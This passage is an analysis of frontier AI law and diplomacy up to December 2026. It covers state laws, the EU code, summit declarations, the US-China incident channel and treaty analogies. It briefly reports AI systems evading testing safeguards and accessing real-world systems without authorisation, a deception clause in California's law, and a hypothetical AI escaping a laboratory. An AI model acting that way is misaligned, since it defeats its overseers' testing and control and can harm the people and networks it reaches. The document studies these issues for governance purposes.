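California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies mainly to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using over 10^26 computing operations. They must publish a safety framework and follow it. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation (California Senate Rules Committee, 2025). For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, the EU's maximum would be $300 million.

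New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, borrows many definitions from California's law, as the Carnegie Endowment found. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* describes one addition, a new state office that enforces the law and is funded by fees from developers. Dougherty's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports that Illinois followed in July 2026 with a law based on California's and New York's.

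South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026 and covers much more than frontier models. For models above a computing threshold, which the government also set at 10^26 operations, developers must identify and reduce risks throughout the model's life, set up a system for handling safety incidents, and report to the science ministry. They do not have to publish a framework. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government said it would not impose fines for at least the first year.

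### From the Seoul text to the statute book

The table compares the Seoul commitments with the statute in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) and the EU code in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

| Subject | Seoul commitments, 2024 | California's SB 53, 2025 | EU Code of Practice, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Publish one by the Paris summit | "Write, implement, comply with" and publish one, and review it every year | Adopt one and give regulators an unredacted copy |
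| Risk thresholds | Set them, and do not "develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards cannot keep risks below them | Describe how the company sets and assesses them | Set measurable risk tiers, and proceed only if the risks are acceptable |
| Changes to the framework | Announce them and give reasons | Publish the new version and a justification within 30 days | Log each change and the reason for it |
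| Outside evaluation | Explain "how, if at all" outsiders are involved | Describe the company's approach, and report how far outsiders were involved with each model | Use independent evaluators, with exceptions |
| Incident reports | No specific promise | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

The pledge to publish a framework became law more fully than any other. California's SB 53 lets each company write its own rules and makes it illegal to break them, but the company can still change them. The law would not have prevented Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause in February 2026, as long as it published the new policy and a justification within 30 days. Making promises legally binding also gives companies a reason to promise less, much as Canada's binding Kyoto target gave it a reason to leave the protocol.

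The promise to stop survives only in the EU code. Companies still decide for themselves what risk is acceptable, but they must build in a safety margin, include at least one risk tier that the model has not reached, and justify their decision to regulators. This makes it harder for them to set the limit to suit their next model. The rule applies only to companies that sign the code, and Meta, which had signed at Seoul, refused to sign it.

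Outside evaluation met the most resistance. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, California's lawmakers added a duty to hire outside evaluators in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. New York's lawmakers did much the same after fierce opposition. Both states ended up close to the Seoul wording, which a company could satisfy by explaining that it used no outside evaluators. The EU code goes further, but exempts models that resemble one already considered safe and companies that cannot find qualified evaluators. Illinois went further still by requiring an independent audit of each developer's safety practices every year (Edinger, 2026, *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*).

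Incident reporting has no direct counterpart in the Seoul text. The closest provision, in the copy kept by AGORA, is that companies should share details too sensitive to publish with trusted bodies such as their home governments. California also gave that idea some legal force by requiring large developers to send the state's emergency office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. These summaries are due every three months unless the company sets another reasonable schedule.

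### What the drafters cited

A law can resemble a pledge without being influenced by it, and the best evidence of influence comes from California. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in September 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), cites the Seoul commitments several times as a source of transparency, but concludes that they and other existing rules leave important gaps. SB 53 was still a whistleblower bill when the state Senate passed it in May 2025, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025). Lawmakers added the duty to publish a safety framework after the experts reported in June.

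The statute's findings cite the experts' report and state that the major developers already publish frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them report consistently enough. According to the California Senate Rules Committee, groups that sponsored the bill told senators that the framework requirement was "in line with voluntary commitments that companies have already made".

California might well have imposed the same duty without the Seoul summit. Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, three months before the summit, and it already required developers to adopt safety protocols. Anthropic and OpenAI had published theirs in 2023. The summit probably helped by making frameworks common enough for lawmakers to call them an industry best practice. The sponsors described the bill's requirements as "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing". If so, SB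 53 changes little about what the leading companies do, and its main effect on them is to make backsliding more visible.

New York lawmakers used the pledges to argue for the RAISE Act. TechRepublic's *RAISE Act* quotes Alex Bores, who wrote the bill, as saying that "all the RAISE Act does is put those commitments into law". The New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* similarly argued that many companies had promised safety plans but no law required them. Bores, in *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry’s race to the bottom*, also argued that companies had failed to meet their voluntary commitments. Even a weak pledge can therefore help lawmakers, who can cite companies that keep it as evidence that a law is practical and companies that break it as evidence that one is needed. Bores may have been thinking of the White House commitments as much as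 those from Seoul.

The summits had less influence on the EU's duties. Negotiators had settled the AI Act's main terms by December 2023, and governments gave it their final approval on 21 May 2024, the day the Seoul summit opened. The code came later, but its provisions on frameworks and on when to stop do not mention Seoul. Its drafters had a legal reason to use the Seoul text, because the Act calls for codes to take "international approaches" into account, and Velasco and colleagues expected them to use it. The summits' influence is easier to prove on a smaller point. When companies list a model's risks, they must consider relevant information from bodies that EU regulators endorse, and the code's example is the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which leaders had proposed at Seoul.

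South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act seven months after the country co-hosted the summit, which suggests the summit may have influenced the law. But the Assembly's members had been considering AI bills since 2020, and the act resembles the Seoul text less closely than California's law does.

CSIS attributes the similarities to what it calls coevolution, in which the same companies, academics and campaigners worked on all the texts at about the same time. Yoshua Bengio, for example, supported SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on the EU code. He also led the International AI Safety Report, which governments had commissioned at Bletchley. RAISE's sponsors cited that report in the New York State Senate's *Europe’s New AI Rules Make Clear—the RAISE Act is Feasible and Necessary*. If CSIS is right, similar wording is weak evidence that the Seoul commitments caused any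 particular law. But the summits were one of the places where these people met and worked.

Some features of the laws have a different origin. The threshold of 10^26 operations comes from an executive order that President Biden signed two days before the Bletchley summit. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the threshold remains in the state laws.

### Delays and attempts to override the states

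A binding law can also be delayed by more than a year before it is first enforced. In 2026 the EU finalised the Digital Omnibus, which postpones the AI Act's rules for "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants, by 16 months. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) note in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that the Act's transparency rules still took effect in August. The delay does not apply to the Act's duties for frontier models, which are the ones that overlap with the Seoul promises.

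In the United States, the federal government has tried to stop states from regulating AI. Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws in 2025, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop it. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funds from states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a national law that would regulate AI lightly and override state laws. Congress had not passed one by June, when CSIS finished its review. The president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, so state laws remain in force unless Congress overrides them or a court blocks them.

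The administration's own rules for new models remain voluntary. Tanner and colleagues describe a June 2026 order under which developers may give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release. The order expressly rules out compulsory licences or approval.

A federal law could end or extend the shift from pledges to legal duties. If Congress overrode the states without replacing their laws, the duties in California, New York and Illinois would disappear together. If it adopted the framework duty, that duty would apply nationwide and no state could repeal it. According to CSIS, the state laws could serve as a model for a federal one. California's law already lets the state accept reports made under a federal incident-reporting rule if that rule is roughly as strict as the state's own.

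### A treaty from outside the summits

The members of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, negotiated a binding convention on AI with several other countries, including the United States. Critics of the summits usually recommend this approach. The convention was adopted on 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul summit, and opened for signature that September. The United Kingdom signed it, as did the United States under President Biden.

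The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2026), in *What Does AI Success Look Like?*, report that 18 countries and the EU had signed it by March 2026 but none had ratified it, so it bound nobody. By then it had been open for signature for eighteen months, whereas the Montreal Protocol entered into force less than sixteen months after it opened. California, New York and the EU completed their rules for frontier AI while the convention remained unratified.

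Even if the convention were in force, it would not serve the same purpose as the Seoul commitments, because it concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law and sets no thresholds for dangerous models. It does not cover national defence, and governments need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, although those activities must still comply with international law. Research and development are also exempt unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. For private companies, each government can either apply the convention's principles directly or address the risks by other means.

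### Whether similar laws amount to coordination

The laws are less alike than their common vocabulary suggests. Incident reporting is a good example.

| Hypothetical event | EU code | California |
|---|---|---|
| Thieves copy a model's weights and nobody is hurt | Report within 5 days | No report required |
| A user poisons one person with the model's help | Report within 10 days | No report required |
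| A biological weapon made with the model's expert-level help kills 60 people | Report within 10 days | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if more lives are in immediate danger |

California's lawmakers mostly limited the reporting duty to catastrophes and to cases where theft of a model's weights or loss of control injures someone, though they also included models that dangerously deceive their developers. Developers may therefore not have to report a theft that injures no one, even though weight theft is among the events other governments would most want to know about.

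The laws also cover different models. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. CSIS cites May 2026 estimates from the research group Epoch AI that put three models above the American threshold and around fifteen more between the two thresholds. These counts are probably too low because companies seldom disclose training compute. Anthropic built none of the three models, yet it has published a compliance framework for the state laws.

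For published frameworks, the differences may not matter much. This is close to a coordination game, because a company can adapt one document for several governments, and a government that copies its neighbours' rules saves everyone trouble. American state lawmakers have coordinated deliberately, though all within one country. Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and New York and Illinois treated it as one. Legislators from all three states have since signed a joint letter, released by the California Senate, asking the leading laboratories to negotiate an agreement on the pace of development, with independent checks.

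No government has promised another that it will keep its AI law. A state legislature can repeal a statute without giving foreign governments the year's notice required to leave the Paris climate agreement. Repeal is still slower and more public than declining to sign the next declaration, which took the United States one day at the Paris AI summit. The change of policy in Washington ended the federal government's part in the summit pledges, but it did not stop state lawmakers from building on them. American states passed all three of their laws after the refusal in Paris.

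Separate laws can also apply to companies whose governments have lost interest. The AI Act covers anyone who sells a model in the EU, wherever they are based, which gives the EU leverage over outsiders that the summits never had. It does not apply to developers that stay out of the EU market.

Separate laws are weakest where restraint costs money. If the EU forced a company to withhold a model while its rivals sold similar ones freely in the United States and Asia, European customers would lose access to the model but still face much of the risk from the rivals' models. Pressure to relax the rule would grow. A treaty could oblige other governments to impose the same restriction, though it would not remove that pressure. At present, if one government repealed its law, the others would have no legal ground for complaint.

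## International AI agreements since February 2025 and how far the precedents fit

Since the Paris summit of February 2025, governments have issued three more joint declarations on AI, and the United States and China have agreed to warn each other about serious incidents. None of these is a treaty. Both countries endorsed only the vaguest of the three declarations.

### New Delhi, February 2026

The United States endorsed the New Delhi declaration a year after refusing to sign in Paris. China and Britain also endorsed it, so the main AI powers once again backed the same text. The declaration has seven themes, including skills, science, energy use and wider access to AI. Its initiatives are voluntary, and the signatories relied mostly on industry's own measures for safety. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the summit that the administration totally rejected global governance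 of AI. The American endorsement is therefore better evidence that the declaration required little than that US policy had changed.

Leading companies separately promised at the summit to publish aggregated data on how people use AI and to test models in more languages. They did not update their Seoul promises on risk thresholds. Outside the summit series, the UN General Assembly decided in August 2025 to create a 40-member scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments, neither of which can bind anyone.

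### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Finland and Norway organised a more pointed statement in September 2026, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The signatories wrote that AI systems had recently been "circumventing testing safeguards" and "gaining unauthorized access to real-world systems". They asked companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and enough access for independent evaluators. They also asked governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

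Leaders or foreign ministers from 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya and Singapore, were the first to sign the call, along with the president of the European Commission. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 signatory countries the next day and noted that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed. The call remained open to other leaders.

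Nearly everything in the call is a request to others. The signatories set themselves no tasks or deadlines, and few govern a country where a company trains frontier models. They also asked companies to make testing mandatory, which only governments can do for a whole industry. The call is still the clearest statement by any group of leaders in favour of an international body with a role in verification. In *We must pressure AI companies*, a response from the Future of Life Institute, Brakel (2026) called the proposed institution an excellent first step but wanted binding oversight and more investment in verification technology.

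### The American and Chinese incident channel

ABC News' *Bessent* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 September 2026 that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Presidents Trump and Xi accepted the idea during Xi's state visit to Washington that week. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes closely matching statements from both governments. The two governments agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on risks and benefits, with talks to follow by November. The American statement refers to AI as "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for it.

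Kelly, Mishra and Murphy point out in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the two presidents ended the summit without a formal AI agreement. Two months later the public still did not know who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Even a simple channel could be useful. Suppose an AI system escapes from an American laboratory and damages a Chinese network, and Chinese officials cannot tell whether the damage was deliberate. Let p be the probability that it was. In this invented example, China gains 6 by retaliating if the damage was deliberate and loses 10 if it was an accident. On average, China gains from retaliating when 6p > 10(1 − p), or p > 0.625. A prompt American warning could bring p below that level, particularly if it included technical details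 that helped Chinese engineers stop the system, because an attacker would be unlikely to reveal them.

Both governments would want such a warning to get through, so the channel is close to a coordination game and needs little enforcement. The channel would not help much with a promise to hold back dangerous models, because a government breaking that promise would have no reason to report itself.

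Bessent raised expectations for the November talks in a speech on 10 November, saying that the US and China expected to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC they had agreed it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant. On the same day, he said he would not allow strong regulation of AI.

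Bessent described a more specific result in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, but also that neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a human. The second version is narrower and would leave thousands of small decisions about targets and defence to machines.

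In the Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (edited by Xiong, 2026), Xi calls on the two countries to guard against AI's security risks and keep it under human control. The account does not mention military decisions. Xi had gone at least as far with President Biden in November 2024, when the two affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. None of the accounts from Shenzhen reports a written agreement on AI or a way to check what the armed forces do. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

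### The Paris Call

President Macron brought together about fifty leaders, executives and researchers on 9 November 2026, many of them by video. The resulting *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026) is the first of these declarations that governments and companies signed together.

Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, listed six countries and ten companies as signatories, but the official list in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) has nine of each. The governments on the official list are Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The companies are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Synthesia. Britain therefore signed a text on frontier safety in Paris less than two years after it refused to sign one there because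 it had too little substance. Bessent joined the discussion, but the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta.

The signatories promised to establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format in a shared repository. They also promised that developers would disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and would build mechanisms to shut a model down, "including during training and internal use". Everyone would work on sharing information about serious incidents, and governments would give whistleblowers secure channels.

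The promise about shutdown mechanisms goes beyond most earlier texts because it covers models a company has not released. But none of the promises has a date, and some of the others have large exceptions. Developers will support independent evaluation only "where appropriate" and "consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company could comply without changing anything. On incidents, the signatories agreed to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

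CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, criticised the Paris Call as too weak, Stanciuc reported. The text sets no shared limits on risk. In September 2025, CeSIA had helped to organise an appeal for governments to agree on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026. More than 200 people signed it, including ten Nobel laureates, according to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI*. With less than four weeks until that deadline, the nearest thing to a red line is an agreement on military decisions that Bessent says Trump and Xi reached.

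Macron presented the result as commitments from everyone on three priorities: independent evaluation, alerts about serious incidents, and the responsibility of developers. Defenders could also reply that the signatories left enforcement to national law. The signatories promised "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities establish or recognise, under those authorities' oversight. In the European Union, that adds some political weight to duties that regulators can already enforce, but in countries without such standards, companies have nothing to comply with.

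### Whether the later texts build on Seoul

At Seoul in 2024, ministers set out a plan for risk thresholds and companies promised safety frameworks, both due by the Paris summit. The later texts cover some of the same subjects but are less definite about dates.

| Text | United States | China | Most specific item | Deadline | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul ministers' statement, May 2024 | Signed | Did not sign | Develop proposals on risk thresholds | The Paris summit | None |
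| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | Endorsed | Endorsed | Voluntary initiatives on access, skills and trust | None | None |
| Call for Control, September 2026 | Did not sign | Did not sign | Explore an international institution | None | A task for the proposed institution |
| US-China agreement, September 2026 | Agreed | Agreed | A channel for reporting AI incidents | Talks by November 2026 | None announced |
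| Paris Call, November 2026 | Did not sign | Did not sign | Mechanisms for shutting models down | None | Independent evaluation, with exceptions |

The Paris Call has the clearest link to Seoul. Its signatories named the Seoul commitments, a G7 meeting and the Call for Control as part of the groundwork for their own commitments. They also gave a role to the network of AI safety institutes that leaders had proposed at Seoul, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network has continued through a change of government in Washington and a change of theme at the summits.

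The Paris signatories promised to be able to shut a model down, but unlike the companies at Seoul, they did not promise to stop if risk reached a certain level. Only five of the sixteen Seoul companies are on the Dutch list, and one of those five, Mistral, still had no safety framework in June 2026.

The Call for Control retains the thresholds, which would trigger a meeting of states. But the signatories did not refer to the Seoul ministers' unfinished work or ask anyone to complete it. Separately, the United States and China held one round of AI talks in Geneva in May 2024, a week before the Seoul summit, and did not arrange another before Biden left office.

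Membership has fallen as the promises have become more specific. Eighty-nine countries and organisations joined the New Delhi declaration, about twenty countries joined the Call for Control, and nine joined the Paris Call. This pattern fits the theory of Downs and colleagues, although none of the texts is deep enough to test it properly.

### Does AI resemble ozone, climate or nuclear security?

Velasco and colleagues used the ozone comparison to argue for a narrow agenda. AI resembles the CFC market in that a few large companies make the product and a few governments can regulate them. But nobody sells a safe substitute for the most capable model, whereas chemical companies could sell substitutes for CFCs, and no single quantity in the environment rises when a company trains a dangerous model.

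Writers on AI governance usually compare it with climate policy when they discuss scientific advice or delay. The International AI Safety Report has a similar purpose to the reports of the UN's climate panel, but it appears about once a year, with shorter updates in between, while the panel takes five to seven years to complete each full assessment. Perlo's warning about delay is also based on the climate talks. The comparison is weaker on the number of parties, because there are far fewer frontier AI developers than greenhouse gas emitters.

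The most ambitious proposals are modelled on arms control. In May 2023, Sam Altman and two other OpenAI leaders suggested the world would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency for the most powerful AI projects, with authority to inspect them. Fortune (2026) described a July 2026 letter calling for tools to verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at once. It also reported that some experts favoured a deal similar to nuclear arms control.

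Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis of Chatham House, a London research institute, argued in 2023 that the nuclear model would not work for AI. Nuclear inspectors track a few well-defined materials, while AI is hard to define and much of it is software that people can copy. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor added that restrictions on access to AI would become harder to enforce as capable models became cheaper to build, and they preferred to strengthen society's defences.

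Others reply that inspectors could track the hardware. In 2023, Mauricio Baker examined the record of nuclear verification and concluded that verifying AI agreements could become about as manageable as verifying nuclear ones if governments prepared early. They would need ways to inspect chips without exposing commercial or military secrets, and a partial inspection system that they could expand quickly once they had the political will.

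AI agreements are compared to the nuclear security summits less often than to arms control, but the summits are closer in form because they also relied on pledges. However, a country has to ship out its uranium only once, and AI has few equivalent steps. A company that delays one model has to decide again about the next, and a developer cannot take back a model whose weights it has published.

Which analogy fits also depends on the type of danger. Scott Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* (2007) distinguishes problems where everyone's efforts add up from those where the result depends on the weakest link. Climate change is mainly additive, so a country that cuts its emissions helps even if others do not.

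The risks of accidents in AI laboratories are additive too. Suppose ten companies each have an independent 1 per cent chance of causing a serious accident in a year. The chance of at least one accident is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6 per cent. If nine of them cut their own risk to 0.1 per cent and the tenth does nothing, the total falls to 1 − (0.999⁹ × 0.99), or 1.9 per cent. An agreement without one large company would still prevent most accidents, unless that company raised its own risk to get ahead.

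Deliberate misuse is closer to a weakest-link problem. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon can look for the model with the poorest safeguards, so nine careful companies offer little protection if a tenth sells an equally capable model with no safeguards. The Paris Call could therefore do something to prevent accidents without Google, Meta or China, but much less to prevent misuse.

### AI and the five conditions

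The ratings for AI below refer to the international position in December 2026.

| Condition | Ozone | Climate | Nuclear security | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few essential parties | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Observable behaviour | Mostly | Mostly for energy | For shipments of material | For releases, but hardly for internal work |
| Affordable compliance | Yes | More than in 1997 | Yes, with American money | For reporting, but not for long pauses |
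| Repeated meetings with deadlines | Yes | Yes, though many miss them | Until 2016 | Meetings, but few deadlines |
| Leverage over outsiders | Strong | Weak | Weak | Potentially strong, but little used for safety |

AI fits the precedents best on the number of parties. The Future of Life Institute's latest index covers nine leading developers, and all except Mistral belong to American or Chinese companies, so two governments could regulate eight of the nine. Bessent called the two countries the "No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers in the world", according to ABC News. A small number is less helpful when the parties are rivals, and no declaration that includes both countries has yet contained a specific promise about frontier models. Published weights also increase the number of people whose actions matter. The Paris Call's developers acknowledged the risk that users will remove the safeguards from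 open models.

Outsiders can observe some stages of a model's life more easily than others. Anyone can see that a company has released a model, and evaluators can test it. Large data centres are visible from space and use a lot of electricity, but a satellite image does not show what the chips inside are computing. Outsiders learn about training and internal use mainly from the company, so cheating could last longest at those stages.

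Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to narrow this gap in 2023. Each specialised chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights in its memory. Developers would keep enough records of a training run to show how they had produced those weights. Inspectors would then check a sample of chips against the records, while governments monitored chip sales so that nobody could secretly build up a large stock. If it worked, the scheme could reveal an unauthorised training run within months, which would reduce k, the number of rounds in which cheating goes unseen in the prisoner's dilemma model. But the scheme depends on technology and access that governments have not arranged. In September 2026, Brakel was still calling for investment in hardware verification.

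Promises of restraint differ in how much they require companies and governments to give up. Publishing test results or reporting an incident takes little extra work for a company that already employs safety staff. Holding back a profitable model means losing revenue, and governments also fear losing military and economic advantages. Trump has resisted slowing AI development because he believes it would help China catch up, according to ABC News. His administration has accepted some losses on its own terms, as when Anthropic had to suspend two models for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls. That is evidence that Washington will restrain its companies for national security, but not that it will promise other governments to do so.

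Leaders have had plenty of opportunities to meet. At the G7 summit at Evian in June 2026, Macron urged the wealthy democracies to regulate advanced AI together, and Altman called for an "international forum" on guardrails (WGAU, 2026). The UN Security Council discussed AI in September. Britain wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, has said he hopes to broker a global agreement during the British presidency.

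The AI summits are becoming less frequent. The gap was under seven months between Bletchley and Seoul, about nine before Paris and twelve before New Delhi. The next summit is due in Geneva in June 2027, sixteen months after New Delhi. Suppose governments respond to broken promises only at these summits, and a year's delay reduces the weight of the future to 0.76, as in the earlier example. The weight δ from one summit to the next is then about 0.85 with a seven-month gap and 0.69 with a sixteen-month gap. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a promise survives two rounds of hidden cheating only if δ is at least 0.71, so the sixteen-month gap is slightly too long. Governments can also respond between summits, but only if someone has told them what happened.

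Leverage is the condition on which AI differs most from climate. Training a frontier model takes large numbers of advanced chips, and few countries control the supply. The Netherlands and Japan, which make much of the equipment used to produce those chips, both signed the Paris Call. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines. In principle, these countries could sell only to buyers that meet agreed safety rules, much as the ozone treaty's members restricted trade in CFCs.

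Governments have used their control of chips mainly to gain an advantage over China. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions again, including on Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad. Such controls give China a reason to build its own chip industry. Bessent said there had been few Chinese orders for the best American chip still available to China because the country was trying to do this, though he thought it was probably many years behind (AsiaOne). Trade restrictions worked for ozone partly because a country could escape them by joining the treaty. No country offers China advanced chips in exchange for signing a safety agreement.

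### Can a treaty keep up?

AI can change greatly in much less time than the Kyoto Protocol took to enter into force. In May 2024, the ministers at Seoul described a model escaping human oversight as a danger to prepare for. By September 2026, 28 months later, the leaders who signed the Call for Control were describing AI systems that had bypassed safeguards and entered real-world systems without permission.

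Treaties are often slow, but some take effect quickly. The Paris climate agreement entered into force within eleven months of its adoption. After the Chernobyl nuclear disaster in April 1986, when the Soviet Union was slow to warn its neighbours, governments adopted a binding convention on early notification of nuclear accidents in September, and it took effect in October. They moved that fast partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency had published non-binding guidelines on the same subject the year before. The nuclear convention is a closer precedent for the American and Chinese incident channel than a climate or ozone treaty is. Technical work on what counts as a reportable AI incident could be useful even if governments are not yet ready to make it binding. But the nuclear convention followed a disaster, and it only required governments to share information.

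A fixed computing threshold in a treaty could also go out of date before the treaty took effect. Suppose governments agree to inspect every model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and that developers need half as much computing each year to reach the same level of ability. If ratification takes three years, a model as capable as those the negotiators had in mind would need only 1.25 × 10²⁵ operations and would escape inspection. An AI treaty would need a faster way to update its threshold than the ozone treaty's adjustment procedure, which depends on reviews up to four years apart.

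This weakens the case for starting with a detailed treaty more than the case for binding rules in general. A treaty could require governments to report, admit inspectors and meet regularly, while leaving a technical body to set the thresholds. Governments would have to trust that body a great deal, and at New Delhi the United States rejected even the idea of global governance.

### A secretariat and a fixed agenda

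Each host of the AI summits has chosen its own theme, which is how the work on thresholds disappeared between Seoul and Paris. Proposals to reform the series would limit that freedom by fixing part of the agenda and creating a small permanent secretariat to keep the record of promises and prepare work between meetings. The fixed part of the agenda would protect the clear scope that Velasco and colleagues wanted.

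A secretariat could ask each government and company for a progress report in a common format, which governments rejected for the nuclear security summits. It could also publish the names of those that did not reply. Had this been done, Mistral's missing framework would have been on the agenda before the company signed the Paris Call. The parts of the AI summit process with continuing staff have lasted better than the declarations. The International AI Safety Report, which has a secretariat at Britain's AI Security Institute, has continued through three changes of host, and the network of institutes has also kept working.

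But a secretariat cannot stop a country from leaving. The United States is leaving the UN climate convention, which has a large secretariat. The G20 has no permanent secretariat and relies on cooperation between the previous, current and next hosts, so the AI summits could start with that cheaper arrangement. Hosts may also object to a fixed agenda, because they pay for the summit and want it to promote their own priorities.

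One compromise would be a fixed session on frontier safety for the governments and companies most involved, alongside a larger meeting on subjects the host chooses. CSIS found that the size of the Paris summit made consensus much harder but suited France's aim of including more countries. With a separate session, hosts would not have to choose between consensus and broad participation. The session would have to include the United States and China, which have so far preferred to discuss the subject with each other.

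Reformers must also decide whether the summits are the right forum for this work. Burnham favours the G20, the signatories of the Call for Control proposed a UN institution, and the Paris Call created another group with its own unfinished tasks. Shaffer and Pollack's work on competing rules suggests that governments will favour the least demanding forum. A fixed agenda at Geneva would make it harder for them to do so if it included the promises already made elsewhere, starting with the Paris Call's common evaluation framework, which still has no deadline.
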